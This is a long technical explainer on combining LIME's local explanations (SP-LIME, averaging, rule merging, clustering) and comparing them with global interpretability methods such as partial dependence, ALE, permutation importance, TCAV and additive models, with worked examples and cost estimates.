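One loan application that never mentions bankruptcy cannot show how a model treats the word, but a few hundred applications probably include some that mention it. So the best reply to the argument against local explanations is to explain many inputs and combine the results. Ribeiro and colleagues designed the pick step for this purpose. Other researchers have since tried averaging the coefficients, merging explanations into rules and sorting them into groups.

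### How SP-LIME picks explanations

Ribeiro and his co-authors assume that a person has time to look at only B explanations. They choose these with SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"), which looks for explanations that together show as many important components as possible without repeating each other.

SP-LIME starts by explaining all n inputs in a collection. It puts the results in an explanation matrix W, which has a row for each input and a column for each component. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of component j's coefficient in explanation i, ignoring the sign, or zero if the surrogate leaves the component out. Each component then gets an importance score:

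Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

Because of the square root, a word that appears in 100 explanations scores 10 times as high as a word with the same coefficient in only one, instead of 100 times as high. The coverage of a set V of explanations is the total importance of the components that appear in at least one of them:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · [1 if Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V, otherwise 0]

Suppose the collection consists of four newsgroup posts, and the explanations contain four words between them.

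| | "posting" | "host" | "church" | "belief" | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Post 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Post 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Post 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Column total | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 | |
| Importance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |

Finding the set with the highest coverage is easy here but NP-hard in general. There are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 explanations out of 1,000. SP-LIME greedily adds the explanation that raises coverage most at each step. With a budget of two, it picks post 1 first. Post 2 would then add 0.5 for "church", post 3 would add 0.4 for "belief" and post 4 would add nothing, so it picks post 2 and ends with a coverage of 1.7. The best pair is posts 2 and 3, which cover all four words for a coverage of 2.1.

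The greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage. This follows from submodularity, which means that an explanation never adds more coverage to a set than to any subset of it. With a budget of B explanations, adding the best B to the current set would close the whole gap between its coverage and the maximum, so at least one of them must close at least 1/B of the gap on its own. The greedy choice does at least as well. After B rounds the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the maximum, which is always less than 1/e. For a budget of two the guarantee is 75%, and the example reaches 81%.

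### What coverage leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the components that appear in the n explanations. A set with full coverage includes each of those components at least once, but it can still describe the model's behavior poorly.

One reason is that the matrix doesn't record the signs of coefficients. In the earlier model where x2 decides whether x1 raises or lowers the output, most narrow explanations contain only x1, with a coefficient of +1 or −1, and the matrix holds a 1 either way. Once SP-LIME has picked one of these explanations, another with the opposite sign adds nothing to coverage, so the person may never see that the effect reverses.

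Coverage also ignores the size of any non-zero coefficient. An explanation that gives "host" a coefficient of 0.001 covers the word as fully as one that gives it 0.2. If every surrogate for a table gives every column a non-zero coefficient, any single explanation has full coverage, and SP-LIME has no basis for choosing another.

Coverage also doesn't count combinations of features. The words "not" and "good" may affect a sentiment classifier's output differently together than separately. One explanation containing "not" and another containing "good" cover both words without showing their combined effect.

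SP-LIME reduces the time a person spends reading explanations but not the number of model calls, because it has to explain all n inputs before it can pick B of them.

### Tests with simulated and real users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the picked explanations help people choose between models. In a simulation, they added 10 artificial features to product reviews of books and DVDs. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so a model could learn to rely on it. In the test data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it no longer helped to tell them apart.

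They then trained pairs of random forests, each with 30 trees, until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. A simulated user saw B explanations from each forest, marked any artificial features as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the better forest more often than randomly picked LIME explanations did, with a large advantage when B was small.

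This is good evidence that SP-LIME can expose faults quickly, but the faults were of the type that coverage measures. Each was a single feature, and none was rare, since ten random reviews have about an 80% chance of including any given one. The simulated user also recognised every artificial feature on sight. The computation was feasible because the forests were small. At the simulations' 15,000 samples per explanation, explaining all 320 validation reviews would take 4.8 million calls per forest.

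In the next test, people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose between two versions of the classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. For one version, the researchers had removed many of the words that would not help with other texts. To measure how well each version worked on new data, they collected 819 web pages for each subject.

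| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on new web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by accuracy on the newsgroup test data would choose the wrong classifier. Participants saw the two classifiers' explanations of six posts side by side, with six words in each explanation. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and picked the posts either at random or by coverage. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four, and picking posts by coverage helped greatly with both methods. However, the participants knew they were comparing two classifiers. Deciding whether a single classifier is good enough to use is harder, because there is nothing to compare it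 with.

In the last of these tests, people tried to repair the original classifier. Ten participants each saw 10 explanations of 10 words each and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without each participant's marked words, which gave 10 new versions. They showed each version to five more people, and after a third round they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, and more so with SP-LIME than with randomly picked explanations. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average.

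People removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds with SP-LIME, compared with 157 with random picks, probably because random picks repeat words more often. They largely agreed on what to remove, with at least half of them selecting 174 of the 200 words. They saw at most 100 words in each round, so at least half of the removals came after the first. Either the first 10 explanations left out many of the words that people distrusted, or the retrained classifiers relied on new ones.

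### Averaging the coefficients

SP-LIME's importance scores can also serve as a global explanation by themselves, as a ranking of words for the whole model. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested how good this ranking is. They removed words from each document in the order of the global ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Their measure averages the fall over the first K removals and over all documents:

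AOPC(K) = 1/(K+1) · average over documents of Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without its k highest-ranked words)]

The sum runs from k = 0 to K. If removing one word lowers the probability by 0.2 and removing two lowers it by 0.5, the document's score at K = 2 is 0.7/3, or 0.23. A good ranking puts influential words first, so the score should rise steeply at the start.

They used a network that classifies the sentiment of 3,000 short review sentences and another that sorts about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 subjects. On both, SP-LIME's ranking did only slightly better than removing words at random, and no better for the first few removals.

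This probably happens because the score adds up a word's coefficients over all the explanations in which it occurs, so common words rank highly even if they barely affect any prediction. The table gives an invented example.

| Word | Explanations | Coefficient in each | SP-LIME score | Average | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 900 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| "goalie" | 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

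Van der Linden and her co-authors therefore tried ranking each word by its average coefficient, again ignoring signs, over the explanations that contain it. This ranking did much better than SP-LIME's on both tasks. But averaging assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. "Goalie" may be decisive in posts about hockey and irrelevant in posts about medicine, and the medical posts lower its average. An average can also rest on a single explanation, so a name that appears in only one post, with a coefficient of 0.6, would outrank "goalie".

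Their other alternative multiplies the SP-LIME score by a factor between 0 and 1 based on Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a word's importance is spread over the classes. The factor is close to 1 for a word that matters in only one class and close to 0 for a word like "the", whose importance is spread over many. This version did best on the 20 newsgroup subjects, while the plain average was slightly better on sentiment, which has only two classes.

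These results are compatible with the Mechanical Turk experiment. SP-LIME can choose a varied set of explanations even if its importance scores are poor, because every new word raises coverage.

The last column of the table matters when comparing published results, because *NormLime* (2019) gives a different formula for SP-LIME's score. It uses the L2 norm of each column, which squares the coefficients before adding them up, while the 2016 formula adds them up without squaring. The two formulas rank "the" and "goalie" in opposite orders. *NormLime* also proposes its own score, a weighted average in which a coefficient counts for more if the component is important relative to the others in the same explanation.

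### What an average hides

All these scores leave out the signs of the coefficients, but keeping the signs causes a different problem. The next table shows the results for five features with different patterns of coefficients.

| Coefficients across inputs | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 for every input | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| +0.3 for half, −0.3 for the other half | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 for every input | 0 | 0 |
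| +0.03 for every input | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| +3 for 1 input in 100, 0 for the rest | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Averaging the signed coefficients from many local explanations can make a feature whose effect reverses between cases look like one that has no effect, because the positive and negative values cancel. Averaging their absolute values prevents this but discards the direction, so the same feature looks like one that always raises the output. Neither average distinguishes a weak effect in every case from a strong effect in a few.

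The last problem also occurs in real data. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, but the same problem affects LIME. Capital loss ranked eighth by average absolute score but second by range, the difference between its highest and lowest scores, because it had an extreme effect for a few people. Capital gain ranked third by average, with 0.73, but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower average, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%.

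Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom ranked features by average absolute score. When the researchers later showed seven of them several rankings side by side, most looked for features whose rank changed and investigated those. One developer found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant the values were missing or wrong. Some developers worried that comparing rankings would take too long.

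Independent random errors mostly cancel in a signed average, so averaging over 100 inputs cuts the typical error to a tenth. They do not cancel in an absolute average, because every error counts as positive. If a feature has no effect but its coefficients vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, its absolute average will be about 0.008. Drawing more samples per explanation lowers this figure, but explaining more inputs does not.

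Systematic errors remain in both averages. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes a piecewise linear model that does not use one feature in part of its input space. LIME, with its default settings, still gave the feature non-zero coefficients there. An average over thousands of such explanations would contain the same errors, with less of the random variation that could reveal a problem.

Plotting the individual coefficients can recover much of the information lost by averaging them. For the sign-switching model, plotting the coefficient of x1 against the value of x2 shows a jump from −1 to +1 where x2 crosses zero. In this case, a collection of local explanations reveals something about the whole model that no single explanation shows. But the user has to know which plot to draw, and with 100 features there are 9,900 ways to plot one feature's coefficient against another's value.

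A classifier can search for such patterns automatically. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses one to check whether a model treats demographic groups differently. A model might favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that average outcomes are equal. Ferrara trains a second classifier to predict a person's group from the Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, that explain the model's prediction for that person. If the second classifier does better than chance, the explanations differ between the groups. They can differ even if the model applies the same rule to everyone. The Shapley values of a linear model depend on each person's feature values, so if one group has higher incomes, its explanations will differ too. Ferrara counts such indirect influence as unequal treatment, but someone looking for separate rules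 for each group would need a further check.

### Merging explanations into groups and rules

Another way to keep different behaviours apart is to merge only explanations that resemble each other. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) fits the explanations of all inputs together. Leaving out one further term, it minimises

Σᵢ lossᵢ(θᵢ) + β · Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ · ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

where θᵢ holds the coefficients for input i, lossᵢ measures how badly they fit the model near that input, and wᵢⱼ is high for pairs of inputs that should have similar explanations. When β is zero, each input has its own LIME explanation. As β rises, differences between explanations become more costly, so they merge into groups and finally into one. The result is a tree with the individual explanations as leaves and a global explanation at the root.

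For the sign-switching model, the most useful level of such a tree would have two groups, one where the coefficient of x1 is positive and one where it is negative. At the root, the best single coefficient for both groups is zero. The user would also have to find out that the sign of x2 separates the groups.

The paper compares this method with a simpler one that groups finished LIME explanations. The simpler method does not query the model again while merging them, so a merged explanation may no longer match the model's predictions.

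Rules are easier to combine than coefficients because a rule specifies which inputs it applies to. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes deriving a rule for each input and arranging the rules in a tree by similarity. An algorithm then selects a set of rules from the tree that covers all the original ones, balancing how well the set reproduces the model's decisions against the number and length of its rules. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes GLocalX, which likewise merges similar local explanations step by step.

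Merging local rules can produce a rule that covers inputs none of them covered. Suppose a model rejects one applicant under the rule "income below 20,000 and debt above 4,000" and another under "income below 25,000 and debt above 6,000". The smallest rule that contains both is "income below 25,000 and debt above 4,000". It also applies to someone with an income of 22,000 and a debt of 5,000, whom neither original rule covers. The model may well accept this person. With tabular data, this is easy to check by running the model on applicants whom only the merged rule covers.

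*CFIRE* (2025) takes an intermediate approach for tabular data. It finds sets of features that are often important together in the local explanations, then builds rules from only those features. This keeps combinations that SP-LIME's coverage measure would miss. The paper also notes that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, so the global rules depend on which method supplied the local explanations.

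*Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) calls a combination of local explanations "near-global". It says that local methods cannot validate a full model, but that a simple global surrogate may remove subtleties that matter for validation. Combined local explanations can preserve some of these subtleties, as long as they cover inputs where the subtleties occur.

### Why images are harder to combine

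The word "host" is the same component in every post, and income is the same column for every applicant, but superpixel 12 may be a dog's ear in one photograph and part of the sky in another. Averaging its coefficients across images would therefore be meaningless.

SP-LIME fails for the same reason. If each superpixel gets its own column, 1,000 photographs with 50 superpixels each produce a matrix with 50,000 columns, and no two photographs have entries in the same column. SP-LIME therefore cannot detect redundant explanations. It would pick the photographs whose superpixels have the highest total importance, even if these were ten nearly identical pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that images need a property that is comparable between superpixels, such as a colour histogram, and left the pick step for images to future work. Colour would be a crude choice, since snow, clouds and white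 fur could all fall in the same column.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a later method, SpRAy, which compares whole heatmaps instead of individual superpixels. Published by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, SpRAy uses spectral clustering to group the heatmaps of many images by similarity. An unexpected cluster can reveal that the model uses a separate strategy for some of the images. If a classifier recognises certain photographs by a copyright mark in the bottom left corner, their heatmaps will all be bright in that corner and may form a cluster. A cue that appears in a different place each time is harder to find if the heatmaps are compared pixel by pixel. A person also has to work out what the clusters mean.

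Better segments may help too. Knab and colleagues describe DSEG-LIME, which uses the Segment Anything model to divide an image into parts that people find easier to interpret. If a segment covers a whole dog or patch of snow, a person or another model could label it, and the labels could serve as columns shared by all images. SP-LIME and the averages would then work as they do for words, but any labelling mistakes would carry over into the global explanation. The soccer paper mentions methods that start with the whole model, visualising its concepts and then scoring how much each one contributes to a single prediction.

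### Combining thousands of pathology reports

The network used by Dhaubhadel and colleagues codes pathology reports but can abstain when it is uncertain. To reach the 97% accuracy that the cancer registries require, it had to abstain on 79% of reports when coding the tumour type. To find out why, the researchers combined about 13,000 explanations, far more than a person could read. They computed these explanations from gradients instead of with LIME.

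They arranged the scores in a matrix with a row for each report and a column for each word, as in SP-LIME, but kept the signs. When a word occurred several times in a report, they added its scores. Positive and negative scores could cancel, but a word's scores within one report usually had the same sign. They then removed words with little total importance and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows differ most. The first two directions captured most of the variation, so they could plot each report as a point on a two-dimensional chart.

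For lung cancer, the reports that the network had classified formed three rays from the centre of the chart, one for each of three tumour types. The words behind the rays were mostly tumour names, such as "adenocarcinoma" and "squamous". The misclassified reports were more informative. Some lay exactly on the ray of the wrong type, so their text contained evidence only for that type, and the registry's code was probably based on other documents. Others lay between two rays and contained words for both types. The researchers also traced errors to reports with too little information and to overlapping codes, since adenocarcinoma is a kind of non-small cell carcinoma.

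This method avoids several problems of averages because it keeps the signs, the combinations of words and the individual reports. But the charts cover only the four most common tumour types in lung cancer and the four most common in breast cancer, out of the 599 types the network distinguishes. The researchers also took at most 1,000 reports for each combination of correct and predicted type. This made rare errors easier to see, but the number of points on a chart does not show how common each error is. They have not yet shown that acting on the findings improves the network, and they caution that its decisions involve more complex boundaries than a list of keywords suggests.

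### Rare behaviour and the cost of finding it

No method of combining explanations can reveal a behaviour that is absent from all of them. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour present in 1% of inputs, the chance that ten explanations all miss it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. It takes 299 explanations to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

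The next table gives the number for rarer and more common behaviours. The times are based on the two measurements for photographs given earlier, 4.43 seconds on a modern GPU and 10 minutes in 2016.

| Share of inputs | Chance that 10 explanations miss it | Explanations for a 95% chance | At 4.43 seconds | At 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 | 2 minutes | 5 hours |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 22 minutes | 2 days |
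| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 | 3.7 hours | 21 days |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 29,956 | 37 hours | 208 days |

The required number is roughly 3/p, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many explanations. These are minimum figures, because a sample can include an affected input without the reader noticing the behaviour. If LIME's explanations reveal the behaviour in only half of the affected inputs, a behaviour that affects 1% of inputs takes 598 explanations.

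SP-LIME can reduce how much a person has to read, since a computer can explain 299 inputs and show the person ten. But its importance score gives less weight to rare behaviour. Among 1,000 explanations, a word with a coefficient of 0.3 in 500 of them scores 12.2, while one with the same coefficient in only 10 scores 1.7. The score uses a square root, which narrows the gap, but SP-LIME still tends to pick common words first, and the budget may run out before it covers the rare one.

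The large numbers in the table apply when the user doesn't know where to look. A user who suspects where a problem lies can do much better than random sampling. If the behaviour occurs only in applicants over 70, who make up 2% of the population, and half of them show it, explaining five applicants over 70 gives a 97% chance of including at least one who does.

The cautious alternative is to explain every prediction. For 50,000 photographs, the size of ImageNet's validation set, this takes about 62 hours at 4.43 seconds each and 347 days at 10 minutes each. Ten GPUs would cut the 62 hours to about six. At 1,000 samples per explanation, the full set requires 50 million model calls. For 50,000 telephone customers, at the 46 milliseconds per row in the Shapash tutorial, explaining every prediction would take less than 40 minutes on one processor core.

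LIME's two limitations therefore compound each other for images, because the user needs many explanations and each one takes a lot of computation. Even if the user explains all 50,000 photographs and a behaviour appears in none of them, it could still affect up to about 6 in every 100,000 new photographs of the same kind (at 95% confidence), and it could be far more common in photographs from a different source.

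## What methods that describe the whole model offer

Some methods describe a model's overall behaviour without starting from explanations of single predictions. How useful they are depends on what someone wants to know. A bank might ask which columns matter to its loan model across all applicants, whether a higher income raises or lowers the score, and whether the effect of income depends on debt. It might also ask whether the model treats some groups of applicants differently, and where it makes mistakes. Clinicians have similar questions. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review of research with health care professionals, found six studies that stressed the importance of understanding the whole model, including its decision rules and when it makes errors.

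No single method answers all five questions, and the answer to one often doesn't help with the others. For example, a column can strongly affect a model's predictions without consistently raising or lowering them, and a model can make most of its mistakes on a group that it appears to treat like everyone else.

### The main methods

Partial dependence shows how the average output changes with one feature. The user sets that feature to a value v in every row of the data, leaves the other columns alone and averages the model's outputs:

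PD(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, other values in row i)

A partial dependence curve is made by setting one feature to the same value in every row, averaging the model's predictions, and repeating this for a range of values. Setting age to 20 in every row creates 20-year-olds with 30 years of employment, and LIME also creates unrealistic combinations like this. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) demonstrates the problem with a decision tree fitted to 200 points whose two features were almost equal. At low values of the first feature, the partial dependence curve was much too high because the average included combinations that never occurred in the data.

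Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), compares only nearby values. It divides the feature's range into intervals and takes the rows in each interval. For each row it calculates how much the output changes when the feature moves from the lower edge of the interval to the upper edge. The curve adds up the average changes:

ALE(v) = Σₖ [average over rows in interval k of f(upper edge, other values) − f(lower edge, other values)] − constant

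The sum runs over the intervals up to v, and the constant centres the curve on zero. In the 200-point example, the ALE curves were close to the true effects.

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature. The user shuffles one column, so that each row gets a value from another row, and measures how much the model's error grows:

importance of column j = error with column j shuffled − error on the original data

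Permutation importance requires the correct answers for the rows. Another measure, LOCO (leave out covariates), compares the original model's error with that of a model retrained without the column. Suppose a table lists income in both dollars and euros, and the model uses only dollars. Shuffling the dollar column increases the error sharply, but a retrained model could use euros instead, so the LOCO importance is about zero. Permutation importance therefore shows how much the bank's current model relies on a column, even when LOCO shows that other columns could replace it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that importance measures often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated. Fisher (2018) points out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that a feature that is important to one accurate model may be unimportant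 to another, so a ranking applies only to the model it was computed for.

A global surrogate is a simple model, often a decision tree, trained to reproduce the complex model's outputs over the whole population. Its global fidelity can be high even if it uses different features from the complex model. If income and postcode are closely linked, a tree that splits on income may agree with a model that uses postcodes for nearly every applicant. The difference appears only when one changes without the other, such as when someone moves house but earns the same. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement on outputs "external fidelity" and notes that it does not guarantee a similar decision process.

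Images need a different approach because neither pixels nor superpixels keep the same meaning from one photograph to the next. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which tests a concept that the user names, such as stripes. The user runs photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents "striped". The TCAV score for zebras is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in this direction raises the network's zebra output. TCAV requires access to the network's internals and can only test concepts that someone has thought of.

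Some models are readable by construction and need no separate explanation method. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per feature:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + …

For yes/no outcomes, the sum usually gives the log-odds instead of the prediction. Either way, a person can plot every curve and see the whole model if there aren't too many features.

### Results on the sign-switching model

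In the sign-switching model, x2 decides whether the output is x1 or −x1, and both features are again spread evenly between −1 and 1. To find the partial dependence at x1 = 0.5, the user sets x1 to 0.5 in every row. Half of the rows have a positive x2 and return 0.5, and the other half return −0.5, so the average is zero. The average is also zero at every other value of x1, so the curve for x1 is flat. The curve for x2 is flat as well, because positive and negative values of x1 cancel out. ALE also gives flat curves. For example, raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 in half of the rows and lowers it by 0.1 in the rest, so the average change is zero.

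Permutation importance detects both features. Suppose the model's outputs are correct, so its error starts at zero. Shuffling x2 gives half the rows a value with the opposite sign, which changes their output from x1 to −x1 or back. The squared error in those rows is 4·x1², or 4/3 on average, so the mean over all rows is 2/3. Shuffling x1 also gives 2/3. Permutation importance therefore shows that x2 matters as much as x1, but not that x2 reverses the effect of x1.

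A surrogate tree can show the reversal only if it splits on x2. The usual algorithm chooses the split that reduces the squared error most. Here no first split reduces it, because the average output is zero on both sides of any split on either feature, so in a finite sample the first split depends on chance. If the tree splits at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, its four leaves predict 0.5 or −0.5 and account for 75% of the variation in the model's outputs. A tree with a linear model in each leaf needs only one split, at x2 = 0, to match the model exactly.

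The table lists, for each method, a different model that would give the same result.

| Method | Result | Another model with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | flat for x1 and x2 | always returns 0 |
| ALE | flat for x1 and x2 | always returns 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2/3 for x1 and x2 | x1 + x2 |
| Tree with four leaves | 0.5 if the signs match, −0.5 if not | the tree itself |
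| Best additive model | 0 everywhere | always returns 0 |

Global summaries therefore lose information too. Near (0.5, 0.8), a narrow local explanation gives x1 its correct slope of +1, which none of these summaries shows. However, it misses x2, which permutation importance finds. Combining two global methods also helps, because a flat curve for a feature with high importance suggests that its effects cancel out. The user can then look for the feature that reverses them.

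Partial dependence and ALE can disagree when features are correlated. Apley gives the example f = x1·x2, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. The partial dependence of x1 is flat, while its ALE curve is ρ·(x1² − 1), a parabola. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful, because neither should be read alone when the interaction is this strong. A plot of both features together would show the interaction but require more computation.

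### Separating rows that behave differently

Partial dependence averages over the rows, which hides the reversal. To avoid this, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which draw one curve per row. They trained a boosted tree model on 1,000 points from a process much like the sign-switching model. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, but the ICE plot showed lines that clearly rose or fell.

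A milder reversal appeared in real data, where a random forest predicted median house prices in districts of Boston. On average, the age of the houses made little difference to the predictions. Colouring the ICE curves by the number of rooms showed that age raised the predicted price in districts with larger houses and lowered it in the others. The interactions produced differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices.

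Someone still has to choose which feature to colour the curves by. Regional methods automate this choice by searching for a split that makes the curves in each group as similar as possible. In the sign-switching model, a typical ICE curve for x1 is 0.58 away from the average curve (the square root of the mean of x1²). Splitting the rows at x2 = 0 reduces this distance to zero within each group, leaving one rising line and one falling line.

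*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses such splits to build a readable model called a CALM. Its example predicts hourly bicycle rentals. On working days, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they have one broad peak around midday. A GAM averages the two patterns into one curve, but a CALM keeps a curve for each. Adding surfaces for pairs of features to a GAM would make it more accurate but harder to read. On these data, the CALM reduced the plain GAM's error by 83% as much as adding surfaces did. In a test, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from the CALM's curves than from heatmaps of the surfaces.

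*Regional Explanations* also looks for groups, but it groups rows by which features matter to them. Its main example resembles a model that returns x1 + x2 when a further feature s is negative and x3 + x4 when s is positive. If all features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, global and local methods each get part of this model wrong:

- LOCO attributes 25% of the variation in the output to each of x1 to x4. This is correct for the population, but x3 and x4 have no effect on any row with a negative s.
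- For a row with x1 = x3 = 0.8 and a negative s, the Shapley values are 0.6 for x1 and 0.2 for x3, although changing x3 alone would not change the prediction.

*Regional Explanations* proposes R-LOCO, which calculates how much worse the prediction for each row becomes without each feature, then clusters the rows by these numbers. It should separate rows with positive s from rows with negative s, and give x3 and x4 zero importance where s is negative. It would not help with the sign-switching model, because leaving out either feature adds an error of x1² to a row, whatever the sign of x2.

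### Cost in model calls

Suppose a user wants to describe the whole model with a table of 10,000 rows and 20 columns. LIME uses its default of 5,000 samples per row, and partial dependence uses 50 values per column.

| Method | Calculation | Model calls | Rows LIME could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Permutation importance | 10,000 + 20 × 10,000 | 210,000 | 42 |
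| ALE | 20 × 2 × 10,000 | 400,000 | 80 |
| Partial dependence | 20 × 50 × 10,000 | 10 million | 2,000 |
| LIME for every row | 10,000 × 5,000 | 50 million | 10,000 |

ALE needs two calls per row and column, however many intervals it uses, which is a twenty-fifth of the calls partial dependence needs here. ICE curves need no calls beyond those for partial dependence, which is their average. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) suggests using only the deciles of each feature, and with ten values per column, partial dependence would need 2 million calls instead of 10 million. Permutation importance depends on a random shuffle, so a careful user would repeat it. Five shuffles per column would take 1.01 million calls.

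Looking for interactions takes far more model calls. The 20 columns form 190 pairs, and a partial dependence surface for one pair takes 50 × 50 × 10,000 = 25 million calls. ALE takes four calls per row, or 40,000 for one pair and 7.6 million for all 190. A user could save calls by drawing surfaces only for columns with high importance and a flat curve.

LIME can answer a question about one applicant with 5,000 model calls, whereas ALE for every column takes hundreds of thousands. For a question about the whole model, LIME needs 299 explanations to have a 95% chance of including a behaviour that affects 1% of rows. ALE for every column takes about a quarter as many calls as those explanations, but its averaging may hide that behaviour.

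TCAV can take little computation for images. With 50 photographs of striped objects, 50 random photographs and 500 of zebras, it needs 100 ordinary calls to the model and 500 gradients. If a gradient takes three times the computation of a call, the total is equivalent to 1,600 calls, fewer than LIME makes to explain two photographs.

### Studies with users

Researchers have tested local explanations on people much more often than global ones. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 69 studies that used local explanations, four that used only global ones and nine that used both.

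Some studies use both global and local explanations without comparing them. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people recruited online judged an AI system. One group saw only accuracy percentages, and the other also saw a visualisation that combined local and global information, so any difference between the groups could come from either kind of information. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave ten novices and ten experts two global methods, partial dependence and permutation importance, and one local method, KernelSHAP. Half of the participants saw the explanations one after another and half saw them together, so the study compared ways of presenting the explanations rather than global explanations with local ones.

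*The explanation dialogues* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It asked experts about explanations, including local and global versions of SHAP, in the context of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Most found the local version helpful to some degree, while some considered the global one completely unhelpful for understanding the decision. Judging explanations by whether they clarify a single decision favours the local version, since a ranking of features for all applicants cannot show why one was rejected. An auditor looking for discrimination might have preferred the global version.

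The type of task also seems to matter. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), some studies found that adding global explanations improved people's understanding and kept them from trusting the model too much, while others found that it only added to their workload. The benefits appeared in tasks where people cannot easily check a prediction, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. When the input was a text, people could read it and judge for themselves.

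### Readable models or local explanations

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause serious harm. She wants people to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead. A readable model has the advantage that its explanation cannot differ from what it computes.

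On tabular data, readable models are often only slightly less accurate than other models, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but less accurate where interactions between many features dominate. The sign-switching model is an extreme case, since the best additive model for it always predicts zero. CALMs avoid this by allowing several curves per feature. On 24 datasets, they were never less accurate than a GAM, and on more than half they matched or beat a model with pairwise surfaces.

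Choosing a readable model takes some testing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at classification, and methods that search for very compact models took significantly longer to train. The comparison did not include black boxes, so it does not measure how much accuracy a user loses by avoiding them.

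The argument for local explanations is that a complex model may have no description that is both accurate and readable. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), decision trees agreed with neural networks on 88% to 91% of examples in six datasets, even though the researchers had trained the networks to resemble trees. Errors can also be more common for some subgroups than others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that the accuracy of global surrogates for particular subgroups differed from the average by up to 13.5%, and that local surrogates had such gaps too.

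A surrogate for a small region can be both simple and accurate, as Poyiadzi and colleagues argue. This supports LIME only when its neighbourhood is small, and LIME's default neighbourhood for tabular data is not small.

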